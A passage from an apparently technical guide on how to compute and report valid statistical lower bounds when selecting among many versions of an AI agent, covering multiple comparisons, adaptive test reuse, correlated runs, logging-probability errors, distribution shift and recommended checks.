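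Versions are easy to miscount because many are never named. A prompt that the team tried for an afternoon counts as a candidate if the team dropped it because of its score on the test data. If the team measures success under three scoring rules and reports the most favorable result, 20 versions need 60 bounds. A team that checks the results after every 100 runs, and stops when it likes them, has computed up to ten bounds per version.

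The same applies to settings of the method itself. In their training experiments, Sakhi and colleagues tried 100 values of the smoothing parameter λ and applied a union bound over all of them. For one policy and δ = 0.05, this raises the logarithm in the width from 3.0 to 7.6.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documents a public case from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. Developers could test variants there privately and publish only the one they preferred. The paper identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before it released Llama 4. If 27 variants are equally good and have equally many votes, the highest score is about two standard errors too high on average. Votes cast after the choice don't have this bias, so the bias left in a published rating depends on how much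 weight the earlier votes still carry.

A reader who doesn't know how many versions a team tried can calculate the largest number for which the team's claim would still hold. Suppose a version succeeded in 660 of 1,000 runs and the team claims its value is above 0.60. A version with a true value of 0.60 would succeed in at least 660 runs with a probability of about 0.000056. Dividing 0.05 by that probability gives about 900, so the claim holds if the team tried no more than about 900 versions. For a score of 0.63, the same calculation gives a limit of one or two.

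### Candidates designed after earlier scores

Developers normally look at how one version did before they build the next. This doesn't affect the guarantee if each version is tested on new tasks. Those tasks had no influence on the version's design, so its bound is false with probability at most δ/N, however the team used the earlier scores. The team only has to fix N, or the shares of δ, beforehand.

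The guarantee fails if the versions share one set of tasks or logs. Suppose the test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and 19 versions each give a fixed but arbitrary answer to any question and have a value of 0.5. The team then builds version 20, which takes a majority vote of the first 19 after reversing the answers of those that scored below half.

On new questions, version 20 is also right half the time. But on these 1,000 questions, each of the 19 votes is right slightly more than half the time, so version 20 scores about 0.544 on average. With δ divided by 20, the exact binomial bound is about 0.044 below the score. The bound therefore exceeds version 20's true value of 0.5 in about half of all tests, when the guarantee allows this in at most 0.25%.

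Dividing by 20 fails because version 20 could have been many different programs. The results of the 19 earlier versions can fall above or below half in 2¹⁹ ways, and each pattern leads to a different vote. The union bound has to cover every program the team could have built. There are about a million of these over all 20 steps, so the Hoeffding width is 0.092 instead of 0.055. If the team reacts to exact scores, each version has 1,001 possible results and the width grows to 0.26.

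The simplest remedy is to test the final version on new questions. On 1,000 of them, version 20 would score about 0.5, and its bound would be false with probability at most 0.25%.

If new data are too expensive, the team can limit what it learns from the old data. Suppose a colleague keeps the test questions, says only whether each new version beats the best so far by at least five points, and stops answering after three improvements. The possible histories then lead to only 6,195 different candidates over 20 steps, and the width is 0.077. For 1,000 versions in a row, the width would be 0.12, or 0.59 if the colleague never stopped answering. The 19 guessing versions would almost never get a "yes", so the team couldn't build the misleading vote.

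Blum and Hardt proposed a scheme of this kind for machine-learning competitions in *The Ladder* (2015). The leaderboard changes only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and it shows a rounded score. *The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) uses noise instead. Developers query a held-back data set through a program. If the training and held-back scores roughly agree, the program returns the training score. Otherwise, it returns the held-back score with random noise added. Developers therefore learn little from the held-back data unless they have overfitted, and the program gives only a limited number of these noisy answers.

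### When the bound for one policy is wrong

Even with a fixed and fully counted list, step 1 can fail because the data don't meet the assumptions of the inequality.

#### Repeated runs of the same task

Suppose the 1,000 runs of a version consist of 100 tasks with ten runs each. An agent that solves a task once will probably solve it again, so the runs are not independent evidence about new tasks. If results on the same task have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the score is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times as large as for independent runs. The 1,000 runs then give only as much precision as about 182 independent runs, and the standard error is 0.036 instead of 0.0155. A lower bound that ignores the correlation and is set 0.0435 below the score will exceed the true value about 12% of the time instead of 0.25%.

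The team can detect the problem by computing the success rate for each task. If the runs were independent, the 100 rates would have a standard deviation of about 0.155. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same task, it would be about 0.36. The team can correct for this by treating each task's average as one score between 0 and 1 and applying a bound for partial credit with n = 100. Using more tasks and fewer repetitions is better still. The same problem arises in logs that hold many records from one patient or customer.

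If the team promises a success rate only on these 100 tasks, independent reruns of each task are enough for the ordinary bound to be valid.

#### Wrong logging probabilities

In the earlier logs, the old agent wrote a test first with probability 0.1. If the logs recorded 0.09 instead, the estimate for the candidate that writes a test first with probability 0.8 would rise from 0.66 to 0.72.

This error is more dangerous with more data, because the bound is closer to the estimate. With 1,000 records, the bound is so far below the estimate that an excess of 0.06 probably does no harm. With 100,000 records, 2.8 standard errors is only about 0.02, so the same excess will almost certainly make the bound false.

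The team can check the probabilities by computing the average weight, which should be close to 1 if they are right. Here it would be about 1.09. With 1,000 records, chance alone moves the average by about 0.07, so the team wouldn't notice the error. With 10,000 records, chance moves it by only 0.02, and the error would stand out. Storing each probability at the time of the decision is safest, because a later reconstruction may miss a change in the software.

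#### Actions that the logging policy never took

With nonnegative rewards, a lower bound from the plain weighted estimate stays valid when actions are missing, but two common variations remove this protection.

The first is self-normalisation. Suppose a candidate writes a test first half the time, and otherwise asks the customer for more detail, which the old agent never did. The plain estimate from the logs is 0.35, but the self-normalised estimate is 0.70, because dividing by the total weight leaves out the untried half. If asking the customer never works, the true value is 0.35. The factor B in Kuzborskij and colleagues' bound would be just under one half and would correct for this, but a simpler bound around the self-normalised estimate might not. The average weight is 0.5 here, which again shows the problem.

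The other is a reward scale with negative values. Suppose the team scores a deleted customer file as −1. If an untried action might delete files, the logs contain none of that damage, so the estimate can be too high. The team should shift the scale so that the worst possible result counts as zero before applying the weights.

#### Change after the evaluation

All the bounds apply to the situations from which the data came. Thomas and colleagues assume that how situations arise and how rewards follow from them will not change, and they note that the guarantee is only approximate if this assumption fails. They mention that companies often retrain their advertising policies every day because customers' behaviour changes.

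Suppose a version solves 72% of easy tasks and 32% of hard ones, and 70% of the test tasks are easy. Its value on the test tasks is 0.60, and its lower bound after 600 successes is 0.5555. If only half of the customers' tasks are easy, its value for them is 0.52, which is below the lower bound. More test runs would only move the bound closer to 0.60.

The team can compute separate bounds for easy and hard tasks, which makes 40 bounds for 20 versions, and combine them to get a bound for any mixture of the two. If it doesn't know how the tasks will change but is confident that at most 5% will be of a new kind, it can subtract 0.05 from the reported bound, since the reward on those tasks can't be lower than zero. After deployment, it should keep recording results and compare them with the guaranteed value.

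#### Approximate bounds

Some bounds are only approximate. The empirical-likelihood bound, for example, failed too often for small δ in the 2021 tests. Karampatziakis, Langford and Mineiro describe this bound in *Empirical Likelihood for Contextual Bandits*. They consider different ways of distributing probability over the records, keep those that explain the data nearly as well as the best one, and report the lowest value among them. The cut-off for "nearly as well" comes from a distribution that is correct only in the limit, as the number of records grows. They report that their interval improves on earlier proposals in finite samples.

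In Kuzborskij and colleagues' tests, the bound failed because it varied so much from one set of logs to the next. The logs had an effective sample size of about 650, so this wasn't an extreme case. They suspect this variation is why the bound's picks did badly on their eight real datasets, earning between 0.21 and 0.71. The two findings are compatible because an interval can be narrow and well placed on average and still miss the true value too often.

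The 2015 simulation by Thomas and colleagues is more favourable to approximate bounds. Besides the truncated and t bounds described earlier, it included a bootstrap bound, which draws 2,000 random resamples from the data, computes the average of each, and corrects the distribution of those averages for bias and skew. On simulated data with a long upper tail, the bootstrap bound's error rate stayed close to the permitted 5% at every sample size. But Thomas and colleagues warn that the t and bootstrap bounds can both exceed the stated rate on other distributions, and they call methods that use them "semi-safe". The simulation also used 95% bounds, while a list of 20 policies needs bounds that each hold 99.75% of the time.

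A long lower tail can make a lower bound too high, because a sample that misses the rare failures has an average that is too high. A long upper tail is harmless for a lower bound, because missing the rare large values makes the average too low. Suppose a version fails on average once in 500 runs. In 13.5% of 1,000-run tests, every run succeeds, and the t and bootstrap bounds are both exactly 1, whatever δ is. If 20 such versions are tested independently, at least one gets a bound of 1 about 95% of the time, and pessimistic selection then picks one of these. The exact binomial bound for 1,000 successes is 0.994, which is below the true value of 0.998.

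### Checks to run

**A simulation with known values can test the whole procedure.** The team can create 20 artificial versions that all succeed 60% of the time, imitate the real test, and count how often the reported bound is above 0.60. The simulation should include everything the team does in practice, such as repeating tasks, dropping weak versions or tuning a threshold. In 2,000 repetitions, a valid 95% procedure should report a bound above 0.60 no more than about 120 times. If the real versions rarely fail, a second simulation should use values near 1.

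Such a check needs many repetitions to confirm a low error rate. The other four bounds that Kuzborskij and colleagues tested held in all 100 repetitions, but a bound with an error rate of 3% would pass that test about one time in twenty, so the result can't confirm an error rate of 0.25%. For logged data, the open-source library *SCOPE-RL* offers Hoeffding, empirical Bernstein, t and bootstrap bounds, and can report the error rates of policy selection.

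**The team can score identical copies of one policy** by entering the same version under 20 names and giving each copy its own tasks. With 1,000 independent runs per copy and a 60% success rate, the scores should have a standard deviation of about 0.0155. A standard deviation above 0.0195 would occur by chance in only one test out of twenty, so it suggests dependent runs or a change during the test. The top copy should score about 0.03 above the average, which shows colleagues how large a lead luck alone can produce. With logged data, the team can also enter the logging policy as a candidate. Its weights should all be 1, and its estimate should equal the average recorded reward.

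For each candidate, the team should check the largest weight, the average weight and the effective sample size, and see how much the estimate changes when the few records with the largest weights are removed. The effective sample size alone can mislead. Suppose the old agent wrote a test first once in 1,000 attempts and the candidate would do so half the time. In 37% of logs with 1,000 records, no such attempt appears. All the recorded weights are then equal and the effective sample size is 1,000, but the average weight is about 0.5 instead of its expected value of 1, and a test-first attempt would have had a weight of 500. The team should therefore also compute the largest possible weight from the two policies' probabilities.

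The team can recompute the bounds by counting every version, setting, scoring rule and interim look that could have led to a different report, and dividing δ by this true count. If the records are incomplete, it can use a deliberately high guess, because going from 200 to 400 widens the bounds by only about 5%.

### What to report

A reader needs the following to judge a reported bound.

- The chosen policy, its estimate, its lower bound and δ, together with the rule that picked it.
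- The estimates and bounds of all the other candidates, including those that the team discarded.
- The definition of a success or reward, and the population of tasks and the period from which the data came.
- The number N used in the calculation, what it counts, and how the team divided δ.
- When the team fixed the list, and whether it trained, tuned or redesigned any candidate after seeing results on the evaluation data.
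- How often the team or anyone else had used the same test set before, and what feedback they received.
- The number of separate tasks and the number of runs per task, and how the bound allows for repeated runs.
- The inequality or approximation behind the bound, with simulated error rates at δ/N if it is approximate.
- For logged data, the source of the logging probabilities, the average and largest weights, the effective sample size, and any actions that the logging policy never took.
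- Known differences between the evaluation and the intended use, and the date after which the team will check the promise against new results.
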